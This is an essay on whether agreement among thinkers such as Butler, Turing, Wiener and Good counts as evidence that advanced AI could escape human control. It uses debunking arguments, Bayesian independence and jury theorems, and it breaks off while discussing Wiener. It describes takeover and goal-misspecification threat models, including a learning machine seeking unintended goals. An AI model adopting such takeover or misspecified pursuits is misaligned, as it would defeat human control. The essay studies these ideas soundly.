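# Independent convergence on AI danger: what agreement across eras and traditions shows

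## The argument from convergence and the charge it answers

People who think artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control often begin by naming the writers and scientists who have given similar warnings about machines since the nineteenth century. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the large-scale risks of AI, gives the usual list. It starts with the English writer Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. Next are the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), in 1960, and the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. The list then skips to this century, with names such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

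Critch and Russell offer these names only as historical background, but other people base arguments on them. In a comment on the post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one reader describes mentioning Turing, Wiener and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky when talking to people outside machine learning. A listener who suspects that the worry came from a film, an internet forum or a company's press office then learns that eminent people had it before the forum or the company existed.

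That use of the list is the argument from convergence, which is that people who reached the same warning separately cannot all have got it from one disreputable source. The argument concerns the history of a belief, and someone can accept or reject it while undecided about how dangerous AI is.

### What the warning is

AI danger is the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Official documents tend to use a slightly wider notion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. AI danger covers only the cases where regaining control is impossible. It still includes many outcomes short of extinction, since, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, people might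 survive a permanent loss of control and live at the margins of a world they no longer direct.

Two mechanisms recur in the warnings. The first is what Good (1966) called an intelligence explosion. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until machines had left human intelligence far behind. The second is goal misspecification, in which a machine pursues the objective its makers gave it, but that objective differs from what they wanted. Critch and Russell credit this idea to Wiener, who wrote of "the purpose put into the machine". Either mechanism can occur without the other, since a machine that never improves itself can have the wrong goal, and an intelligence explosion could in principle happen with the right goals.

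### Debunking a belief

The argument from convergence answers a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. *Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2023) gives an example. Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob may still be a good student, but Carlos has lost his reason for thinking so, because Bob would have gotten an A even if he were a bad student.

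Philosophers call a discovery of this kind an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a positive reason to think the belief false. Carlos would have one if he saw a pile of Bob's failed exams. The distinction matters for AI danger because a successful origin story would only undercut the belief. *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (Korman and Locke, 2021) gives an example even closer to the charge about science fiction. A woman reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, then learns that the author had no contact with the country and made everything up. She should drop the belief unless she has other grounds for it, but she has learned nothing about whether the butterflies are there.

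Bourget and Mendelovici turn the intuition into a test. Let P be the belief and J the justification someone has for it. The justification collapses when the person learns that J is no more likely to be true if P is true than if P is false:

Pr(J | P) ≤ Pr(J | not P)

For Carlos, J is "Bob got an A from Alice", and the two sides are equal because Alice is generous. For AI danger, J might be "many serious people fear advanced AI". The debunker then claims that serious people would fear it just as much if it were going to be harmless, because films, investors or a sect would have frightened them either way.

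A common retort is that this line of attack commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief merely by its origin. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), starts with a well-known example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and the tobacco industry was quick to bring this up when Western countries later considered their own bans. The history was irrelevant because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

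Boudry thinks, though, that people accuse others of the fallacy far too readily, because a belief's causal history is irrelevant only to someone who already has a rock-solid independent justification for it. His contrasting case is the Ouija board, where a cup slides from letter to letter and the people touching it sincerely believe that a spirit is moving it. Psychologists have found that the participants' tiny, unnoticed muscle movements are enough to push the cup. This finding does not logically exclude ghosts, but hardly anyone who learns of it still takes the messages as evidence for them.

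A belief's odd origin can also be harmless if the believer later gains better grounds for it. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a child in whom a random cosmic event plants the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and who later sees plenty of them. Learning about the cosmic event should not trouble her. The same is true of an engineer who first came to fear AI because of a film and later worked through the arguments, provided that the arguments are good. If they are poor, the fear is as unsupported as a belief taken from a Ouija board.

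People who have studied AI danger disagree about whether it is more like the harm of smoking or the spirit in the cup. Bengio and colleagues report that experts differ on both how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. While this disagreement lasts, it is reasonable to ask where the belief came from, and accusing a debunker of the genetic fallacy is not an adequate reply.

### The origin stories

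A single-cause origin story is the claim that belief in AI danger comes from one source that does not track the truth. Most of these stories appear in newspapers, magazines and newsletters. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) remarks that hardly any scholarly work opposes the talk of existential risk in a rigorous and systematic way, which may be why the stories so often come as a passing remark and so seldom with an account of how the cause is meant to have worked. The main ones are these:

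- Science fiction: people took the fear from tales of robot revolt, a genre that Taipei Times (2023) traces to Čapek's play.
- Religious expectation of an end: Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, finds in the alarm a dose of "eschatological hysteria", eschatology being doctrine about the end of the world.
- A movement and its funders: the fear comes from the rationalists, the community that formed in the 2000s around Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, and from their allies and rich backers.
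- Commercial hype: Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the destruction of humanity as a story that the AI industry itself imposed.
- A general human fear of created beings: AI is the latest golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend, a tale to which *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) links the popular picture of a robot uprising.

The evidence for the movement story is weaker than its popularity suggests. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* connects the panic to Elon Musk and the fallen cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, and both men to effective altruism, a philosophical movement about doing the most good with limited resources. Those connections concern who has promoted the fear recently and don't establish who first had it.

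The hype story has weaker and stronger versions that are easy to confuse. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that for some people such talk might be a marketing strategy, "at least in part". This mildly questions the sincerity of some speakers. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* is about policymakers. Official papers on AI risk from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the words of an open letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. If this account is right, companies helped to carry the idea into government. But a fear can arise for quite different reasons before it spreads for commercial ones, and only Ball's version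 treats the industry as the sole origin of the fear.

Another explanation, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces today's imagined catastrophes to the real threat of nuclear war. The paper introduces it with the words "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". C. S. Lewis gave the name Bulverism to this habit of assuming that people are wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. A debunking argument is supposed to give undecided readers a reason for doubt, so it should not start by assuming that the belief is false.

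Other dismissals sound like claims about where the belief in AI danger came from, but they are objections to the belief itself. The investor Marc Andreessen calls AI danger religious speculation, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) interprets as meaning that nobody can test or falsify it. In that reconstruction, he also argues that the idea contradicts itself, since it requires a machine capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule derails it. The argument from convergence is not meant to answer these objections, and no number of early thinkers who believed in AI danger could answer them.

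### The argument in numbered steps

In the argument against the single-cause stories, the warnings of the listed thinkers count as evidence.

1. Many thinkers gave the same warning.
2. They reached it independently.
3. No single source that ignores the truth could have produced that.
4. So single-cause origin stories fail.

Some people draw a stronger conclusion as well:

5. So the warning is probably true.

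Carlos's case shows the appeal of steps (1) to (4). Suppose he hears that Bob also got an A from a second teacher, who marks independently and fails half her class. Alice's generosity would not explain the second A. If the second teacher had copied Alice's marks, though, her A would give Carlos no further evidence about Bob.

If premises (1) to (3) are true then (4) follows, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. How hard that is depends on which origin story the critic tells. The hype story can be answered mostly with dates, and independence hardly matters. A co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, recalls staying in 2009 with a group of people in California who were already worried, when there were perhaps twenty of them locally. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. However,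 the people in this account belong largely to the circle around Yudkowsky, so the same testimony is what someone who blames the movement would expect. To answer that person, a defender of AI danger has to go back before the movement, to Good, Wiener and Turing. Even Turing may be too late to answer someone who blames fiction, since Critch and Russell themselves write that the risk was first recognized in fiction.

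Most of the historical problems are therefore with premise (2). *History of AI Risk Thought*, an Alignment Forum article by pedrochaves, covers much the same names as Critch and Russell but presents them as a line of influence: science fiction writers pick up Butler's idea, Good builds on the mathematician John von Neumann, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularizes the intelligence explosion, preparing the way for Yudkowsky. Told this way, the history is of a tradition. A tradition may well be right, but its members did not reach their views independently, so the same list cannot also be used as a set of independent discoveries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* provides some evidence of influence, noting that Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* when he raised the loss of control.

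The word "same" in premise (1) raises a smaller difficulty. A worry about misspecified goals and a worry about runaway self-improvement are both about AI danger, but a person could hold either one and think the other confused.

Premise (3) can fail even when thinkers are independent in the ordinary sense of never having read or met one another. In his discussion of religion, Boudry notes that people sometimes cite the universality of religious belief across cultures as a reason to think it true. Cognitive scientists of religion explain it differently. They say humans evolved an oversensitive detector of agents, because missing a real enemy is more dangerous than being startled by rustling leaves, and so people everywhere sense invisible agents that aren't there. If those scientists are right, peoples who had no contact came to agree because they all had the same detector, whether or not the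 belief was true. A general fear of created beings would work in the same way. Of the five stories, this is the hardest to answer with the argument from convergence, because thinkers could share the fear even if they wrote early and had read different books.

### Why (4) does not give (5)

Even if the premises hold and the single-cause stories fail, (5) does not follow. Removing an undercutting defeater restores the support a belief had before but adds none. If Carlos learns that the rumour about Alice's marking was false, Bob's A counts as evidence again, but only as much as one A normally would.

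The warnings could also have separate bad sources, even if no single one explains them all. One witness may have overrated the computers of the day, and another may have had a company to promote. They would then have reached the warning independently, but neither warning would have any value as evidence.

People who sign the same warning that AI could be dangerous can still disagree enormously about the odds. The Irish Times compares two forecasting exercises. In one, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent probability to an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 people, including forecasters with unusually good records, gave a 0.38 per cent probability to AI causing human extinction by the end of this century. The questions and dates differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would make them close.

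Not everyone who thinks the danger is real takes the step to (5). On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer the question *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* partly with the usual dates, adding that they themselves warned Musk and Sam Altman before the pair co-founded OpenAI. But they also insist that executives' motives bear on how far to trust the executives and hardly at all on the behavior of smart machines, and they ask readers to judge the arguments about AI itself. That seems right, and by the same reasoning, a speaker's distinction does not make the danger real.

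Critch and Russell draw a more cautious inference than (5). They take the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which leading scientists and executives signed, to imply that catastrophic risks from AI deserve serious concern. This inference needs much less evidence, but they also describe the statement as a rise in "coordinated" concern, so its many signatures should not be counted as separate discoveries. Agreement among witnesses can raise the probability of a claim without making it probable. The size of the increase depends on how likely the witnesses were to agree if the claim was false.

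## When agreement counts as evidence

How much evidence five warnings provide depends mostly on how the five people came to give them. In an invented example, a thinker who considers the future of machines will warn of AI danger with probability 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.10 if it isn't. A warning from one such thinker is some evidence of danger, because it is three times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. This ratio, 0.30/0.10 = 3, is the likelihood ratio of the warning.

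Suppose also that someone who has heard no warnings gives AI danger a probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, they should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio. After one warning, the odds are 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. If a thinker considered the question and did not warn, the ratio would be 0.70/0.90, which lowers the odds. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and the example is not an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

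### Independence given the truth

If a second thinker also warns, it is tempting to multiply by 3 again. That is right only if the two warnings are conditionally independent, which means that once we fix whether the claim is true or false, one warning makes the other no more or less probable. Let D be AI danger and let A and B be the two warnings. The condition then has two parts:

Pr(A and B | D) = Pr(A | D) × Pr(B | D)

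Pr(A and B | not D) = Pr(A | not D) × Pr(B | not D)

We should hold the truth fixed when judging whether witnesses are independent. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, imagines two logic students, Beth and Chad, who each answer correctly five times out of six. Even if they never look at each other's work, they must agree on at least two-thirds of the questions, because both are good at logic. If we accepted only witnesses whose answers gave no information about each other's, we would have to reject all the reliable ones.

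The same thing happens with the warnings. Before anybody speaks, the probability that the second thinker will warn is 0.11. After the first one warns, it rises to about 0.127, because the danger has become a little more likely and thinkers warn more often if it is real. It is wrong to multiply only if the thinkers tend to agree more than the truth accounts for.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle is about where agreement comes from. If two events happen together more often than chance would allow, and neither causes the other, we should look for an earlier event that causes both. When both lamps in a room go out at once, we suspect a blown fuse rather than two bulbs failing in the same second. Once we know the fuse has blown, we learn nothing more about one lamp from seeing that the other is dark. In general, a common cause makes each event more probable, and the two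 events are independent once we know whether it occurred.

The argument from convergence relies on this kind of reasoning. Its defenders say the common cause is the danger itself, but a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't have caused a lecture in 1951. The cause would have to be whatever facts about machines and goals make AI dangerous, which a careful person could work out in advance. Debunkers propose a different common cause, such as a popular story. Both sides can accept Reichenbach's principle, because it gives a reason to expect a common cause but doesn't help identify it.

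### Five warnings

If five thinkers give conditionally independent warnings, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and the odds become 243 to 19. The probability rises with each warning, from 5 per cent to about 14, 32, 59, 81 and finally 93 per cent. People who find the list of names impressive probably have something like this in mind.

Suppose instead that all five warnings repeat one source, such as a novel that its author was 1.5 times as likely to write if the danger is real. Once the novel existed, the five warnings would have followed whether or not the danger was real, so the ratio for all five together is still 1.5. The probability rises only to about 7 per cent, and it would be the same with five hundred repetitions.

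Most real people are somewhere in between. Let each thinker repeat a familiar story half the time, whatever the truth, and otherwise reason alone. The probability that any one of them warns is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65 if the danger is real

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 if it isn't

The ratio for each warning falls from 3 to 0.65/0.55, or about 1.18. Five warnings together have a ratio of about 2.3, which raises the probability to 11 per cent. A single warning from a thinker who always reasoned alone would raise it more.

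In this last case, the warnings are still conditionally independent as long as each thinker relies on the story separately, so it is correct to multiply their likelihood ratios. But the warnings are poor evidence, because the story has made them common whether or not the danger is real.

The result is worse if the story comes into fashion for everyone at once. If a single coin toss decides whether all five repeat it or all five reason alone, the probability that all five warn is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30⁵ if the danger is real, which is about 0.501, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10⁵ if it isn't, which is almost exactly 0.5. The ratio is 1.002, so the probability that the danger is real stays at 5 per cent. One of these warnings heard alone would have a ratio of 1.18, so all five together are weaker evidence than any one of them. Five people reasoning alone would hardly ever all warn, even if the danger were real,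 so when all five do warn, the story was almost certainly in fashion.

### The effective number of witnesses

Statisticians have a formula for overlap of this general kind. The average of n equally good estimates with uncorrelated errors has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n estimates are then only as good as a smaller number of uncorrelated ones, the effective number of witnesses:

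n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five witnesses, the effective number of independent witnesses is 5 if the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, about 2.8 if ρ is 0.2, about 1.7 if ρ is 0.5, and 1 if ρ is 1. Adding more witnesses soon adds little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.2, a thousand witnesses count as slightly fewer than five independent ones.

The formula is a good corrective to long lists, but I doubt anyone could use it to measure the correlation between Turing's and Wiener's judgments. That would take many judgments from each of them, and here each person gives one verdict on one question. The formula also assumes the same correlation for every pair, though the views of a teacher and a pupil are presumably more correlated than those of two strangers.

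Another problem is that the formula describes averages of numerical estimates, and yes-or-no warnings can behave differently. When one coin toss decides for all five thinkers, the correlation between any two warnings is about 0.54 if the danger is real and 0.82 if it isn't. The formula then gives an effective number between 1.2 and 1.6, although the five are worth less than one. It also ignores the quality of each witness. The thinkers who separately repeat a story half the time give warnings with a correlation of zero, so they count as five full witnesses even though each is weak.

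### Jurors who see the same evidence

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that the probability that a jury's majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, provided that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and their votes are conditionally independent. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of an eleven-member jury is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-member jury about 98 per cent.

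Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, find this conclusion unrealistic and attribute it to the independence assumption. They argue that this assumption requires the state of the world (whether the defendant is guilty) to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is instead the shared evidence, such as fingerprints and testimony, because that is all the jurors see of the crime.

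Dietrich and List prove that, with this change, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows, and that probability is typically below 1. If the evidence points to the wrong verdict in one trial out of ten, a jury of a million will still get about one trial in ten wrong. There may be no jury large enough to establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt counts as reasonable.

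The five thinkers can be in the same position even if each is as reliable as before. Suppose the considerations available to them look alarming with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. Each thinker warns with probability 0.55 when the considerations look alarming and 0.05 when they don't. Any one of them then warns with probability 0.30 if the danger is real and 0.10 if it isn't, exactly as in the original example. But if all five look at the same considerations, their warnings have a joint likelihood ratio of about 5, compared with 243 for independent warnings, and the probability that the danger is real rises to only 21 per cent. The first two warnings already bring it to 20 per cent. The other three add little because it is already fairly clear that the considerations look alarming, and more thinkers looking at the same considerations can't show whether that appearance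 is misleading.

For early writers on AI, the shared evidence would be a handful of primitive computers and some general points about machines that pursue goals. If those points are misleading, any number of clever and honest writers could have independently reached the same wrong conclusion.

In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann make the more general point that opinions can be probabilistically dependent even if each person forms theirs in causal isolation from the others. They distinguish four notions of independence, and which of these holds depends on the network of causes behind the opinions, including any evidence that everyone perceives. In Barnett's example, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others badly, so the whole class tends to get the same questions right and the same questions wrong, though nobody copies. Similarly, a historian who establishes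 that two thinkers never corresponded has ruled out one connection between them, but their schooling may still link them.

Philosophers of science have reached similar conclusions about experiments and expert panels. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that it is not enough for several lines of evidence to rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. Jack Wright distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives. He thinks both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely, but he warns against equating autonomy with probabilistic independence; experts who think for themselves can still all make the same mistake.

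### What a follower adds

Some of the people on the usual lists had certainly read others, so it matters whether someone who takes over an opinion adds anything to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Each disciple is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, yet someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them. To prove this, Goldman splits the joint likelihood ratio into two factors. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two people's believing it:

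Pr(X and Y | H) / Pr(X and Y | not H) = [Pr(X | H) / Pr(X | not H)] × [Pr(Y | X and H) / Pr(Y | X and not H)]

For a blind disciple Y, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, so the joint ratio equals the guru's. Someone who follows the guru only 40 per cent of the time also contributes a factor of 1 if they are as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

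Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Y can meet this condition by forming the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Y can also listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them, so people can read somebody's work and still reason independently about it. Goldman gives little weight to the number of people who agree if they lack such independence. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

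The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2010) also thinks that a few people who reach a belief separately can be better evidence for it than millions who hold it but didn't reach it separately. In a passage that Alves and Posselt quote in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, he remarks that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in recent decades.

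In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alexandra's (2014) review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, Coady also argues that people who can't settle a question themselves may still be good at telling who can, an ability he calls meta-expertise. Even if most climate scientists accepted human-caused warming only because they trusted a few colleagues, their acceptance would still be some evidence for it, because they are well placed to judge which colleagues to trust.

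Coady says much the same about rumours. Everyone who hears one decides whether it is plausible enough to repeat, so a rumour that has travelled far has been judged plausible many times. Alexandra accepts the point about scientists but not about rumours, since people also repeat whatever suits their prejudices. The blood libel, the medieval slander that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes, spread widely among people disposed to believe it. Workplace rumours, by contrast, tend to be accurate and to become more so, because colleagues care about the answer and know who is unreliable. Tales of machines turning on their makers seem to me closer to the blood libel than to workplace rumours. They are gripping whether or not they are true, and for most of their history listeners had no way to check them.

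Jennifer Lackey (2013) rejects the principle that a completely dependent opinion adds nothing. Barnett sets out her argument with an exam in which Anna answers not-p, Beth answers p, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad first considered whether the answer looked right, or whether Beth was good at logic, his agreement adds some evidence, because he might have decided against her. If he would have copied any answer, he is irrational and not Anna's or Beth's equal as a judge of the question, which already explains why his answer adds nothing. Lackey concludes that we never need the principle.

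Barnett's counterexample is about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by how a chicken moves its head, and millions of other people judge by how it struts. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. A chicken walks by, and Dawn judges it female while the millions judge it male. The millions may all have discovered their method separately, but an onlooker should still think male and female equally likely. Lackey's explanation doesn't apply here, because everyone is perfectly rational. Once one of the millions has spoken, the rest add no evidence, because anyone who knew the setup could have predicted their answers. Barnett therefore defines complete dependence by whether someone who knew the first opinion could have been certain of the second in advance, not by whether one caused the other.

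This approach also lets us calculate how much agreement should raise our confidence. Beth's answer alone deserves a confidence of about 0.83. If Chad copies her blindly, his agreement leaves it at 0.83, and if he works independently, it rises to about 0.96. If he copies her but has an even chance of catching any mistake, and never spoils a correct answer, it rises to about 0.91. Agreement can even be stronger evidence than independent agreement when two people are good at different things and so rarely make the same mistake. In contrast, someone who surveys three reliable friends and adopts the majority answer may well be more reliable than any of them, but her opinion adds no evidence for a person who already knows theirs. The same would be true of a scientist who signed a warning about AI only because most of her colleagues had.

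I think the two sides are closer than they sound. A follower with Coady's meta-expertise is more likely to follow someone who is right, and so passes Goldman's own test. Barnett observes that when Chad vets Beth before copying her, the useful evidence is his good opinion of her, which we would have even if he fell ill and missed the exam. If Barnett is right, someone persuaded by another thinker's warning adds support for it only if they were more likely to accept the argument if it was good than if it was bad.

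Whether two thinkers count as independent depends on what the person judging them knows. An old letter, for example, could reveal that their views share a source. Independence can also vary from one question to another. In one of Barnett's cases, Chad copies the answers Beth is surest of and works out the others himself, so only the answers he works out are independent of hers. Similarly, a thinker could take the idea of an intelligence explosion from a colleague but arrive at the idea of goal misspecification alone.

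### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) studies why scientists try to get the same result by diverse means. He argues in a related paper, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, that accounts based on probabilistic independence fail to capture the relevant kind of diversity. On his own account, a new test is valuable so far as it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier tests left open. The earlier results fit both the hypothesis and its rival, but only the hypothesis would lead us to expect the new one.

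The history of Brownian motion illustrates this. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jittering in water and considered whether they might be alive. Testing another fifty species of pollen would not have ruled this out, however independent the tests. Brown then found the same motion in powdered glass and rock, and a single test of that kind was enough to rule it out.

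Warnings about AI can work in the same way. A warning that predates the hype about AI can't be a product of that hype, but it could still come from stories about robots. Ruling out that second explanation takes a warning from someone who had never come across such a story, even if an AI company paid their salary. Two thinkers can therefore be independent relative to one explanation of their agreement and dependent relative to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were independent without saying which explanation is in question.

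A warning that rules out one explanation of the agreement can also make another more likely. Suppose there are only three possible explanations. There is a 20 per cent probability that the thinkers saw a real danger, a 40 per cent probability that commercial hype misled them all, and a 40 per cent probability that people just fear whatever they create. Then someone finds a warning from 1951, which hype cannot explain but the other two explanations account for equally well. The probability that the thinkers saw a real danger rises to 33 per cent, but the probability that people just fear their creations rises to 67 per cent. More warnings from the 1950s would not change those figures if both explanations accounted for them equally well. To strengthen the case for a real danger, someone would need a warning from a thinker who did not share the general fear, or one whose reasons were too specific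 to have come from it.

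## What Turing, Wiener and Good warned of and what they had read

The argument from convergence rests mostly on Turing, Wiener and Good. All three were mathematicians who knew the early computers well. Their influences are fairly easy to trace because each named some of the books and people behind his ideas.

### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing made his best-known remarks on the subject in two BBC radio talks in 1951. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes from the first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which he gave on 15 May. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than we do. Even if we could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He added that pigs or rats might also overtake us in theory, but nobody worries about this because it would take millions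 of years. Machines more intelligent than us, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

The harm Turing describes here is to human pride, and he says very little about losing control. He mentions the off switch only to point out that we would be embarrassed even if we could use it.

In his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) proposed building a fairly simple machine and then educating it. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it through a typewriter keyboard and two extra keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would keep a chronological record of every remark it had heard or made and every move it had played in games. When it had to choose, it would look up what it had done in similar situations and how that had turned out. If the precedents conflicted, a crude rule such as following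 the majority would do at first. Late in its education, the machine would probably have investigated for itself how best to choose.

Only in the last paragraph did Turing assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible and ask what would follow. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon overtake human powers.
2. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
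3. At some stage, therefore, we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

Steps (1) and (2) give little support to (3). A machine can be cleverer than its owner without giving him orders, and Turing does not explain what the machines would want or how they would come to power. His own design could have led him to ask what they would want, because a machine that learns to seek whatever makes its teacher press the pleasure key might end up seeking something the teacher never intended. But Turing did not take this up, and for the takeover he only referred his listeners to Butler.

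### What Turing took from Butler

As Taylor and Dorin recount, Butler wrote a letter about the evolution of machines to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, after reading Darwin. He later reworked it as "The Book of the Machines", a part of *Erewhon* (1872). Turing listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and she thought it might have set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. In 1948 Turing met Nicholas Furbank, who became one of his two closest friends and published a biography of Butler that same year.

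If Turing's mother was right, Butler inspired his whole interest in thinking machines, not just one remark about a takeover. But she said only "possibly", and she was writing after her son's death about what he read as a teenager. Turing also had other influences. He invented the universal machine, the abstract ancestor of the modern computer, in 1936 to settle a question in mathematical logic, and the educated machine of his 1951 talk has no obvious source in Butler's Victorian novel.

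Gonçalves sees Butler's influence as early as 1948. In a report that year, Turing wrote that people are unwilling to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and compared this with the possibility that another animal species might supersede us. Gonçalves reads this as Butler's core idea of machines as a species, although Turing did not name Butler there. But anyone who knew Darwin's work could have made the comparison, so the 1948 passage is much weaker evidence of borrowing than the 1950 bibliography.

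Turing did not need his own copy of *Erewhon* to be reminded of it. English newspapers were already mentioning Frankenstein in November 1946, when a speech by Lord Mountbatten, which drew on Turing's early projections, started a public argument about "electronic brains". In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he did not see why a machine should not eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, promptly wrote to the paper, more than a year before Turing cited Butler in print, that even materialists would feel they had to guard themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines.

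### Whether Turing meant it

Readers disagree about whether Turing meant his warnings, which are evidence of what he thought only if he did. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's main papers, called his 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people who feared machines running out of control, though she allows that the humour had a serious edge. Turing's student Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, always with a smile and sometimes with a giggle.

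Gonçalves thinks the remarks were satire aimed at intellectuals in positions of power. His best evidence is a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. Turing divided the people who would work with the new computer at the National Physical Laboratory into masters, who would plan its instructions, and servants, who would feed it cards. He predicted that the computer would in time take over both jobs. The masters might refuse to let this happen and surround their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish", and he called this reaction a very real danger.

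Turing returned to the same targets in later years. In 1948 he dismissed people's dislike of having intellectual rivals, along with the religious charge of "Promethean irreverence", as purely emotional objections. In 1950 he attributed the fear of thinking machines to people with their heads in the sand, who hope such machines are impossible because the consequences would be too dreadful. In the 1951 talk he told intellectuals that they were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. According to Gonçalves, Turing sincerely believed that such machines were possible and hoped that they would spread power more evenly.

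The case for a target is strong, but the case for Turing's political hopes is weaker. Gonçalves puts a lot of weight on the idea that individuals, rather than states or corporations, would own and educate the machines. One of his main pieces of evidence is a joke, recalled by Turing's Manchester colleague Max Newman, about proud owners repeating the funny thing their machine said that morning.

This reading only partly weakens the argument from convergence. AI danger is a claim about what could happen, and someone can believe it cheerfully. If Gonçalves is right, Turing still sincerely believed that machines could far outstrip us, but he may not have believed that they would take control. His sentence about control is the most likely to be a flourish, because it comes at the very end, has hardly any argument behind it, and refers to a satirical novel. Suppose there was an even chance that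 Turing would have ended his talk that way for effect, whatever the truth. With the invented figures used earlier, the likelihood ratio of his remark falls from 3 to about 1.18, the same as for a thinker who repeats a familiar story half the time.

The reading also helps those who argue that AI is dangerous to answer the most difficult rival explanation for the warnings, that people just fear whatever they create. Turing looked forward to thinking machines and laughed at those who dreaded them, so dread is unlikely to have led him to his prediction. But the more he was joking, the less certain it is that he was predicting anything.

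### Wiener and the literal-minded machine

There is no similar doubt about Wiener, who repeated his warnings in earnest for well over a decade and argued for them far more fully. In a revised edition of his 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that the danger lay in what people make of the machine, not in the machine itself. He thought Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant a grasp of which purposes to pursue. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested in the mechanism and not particularly in the music.

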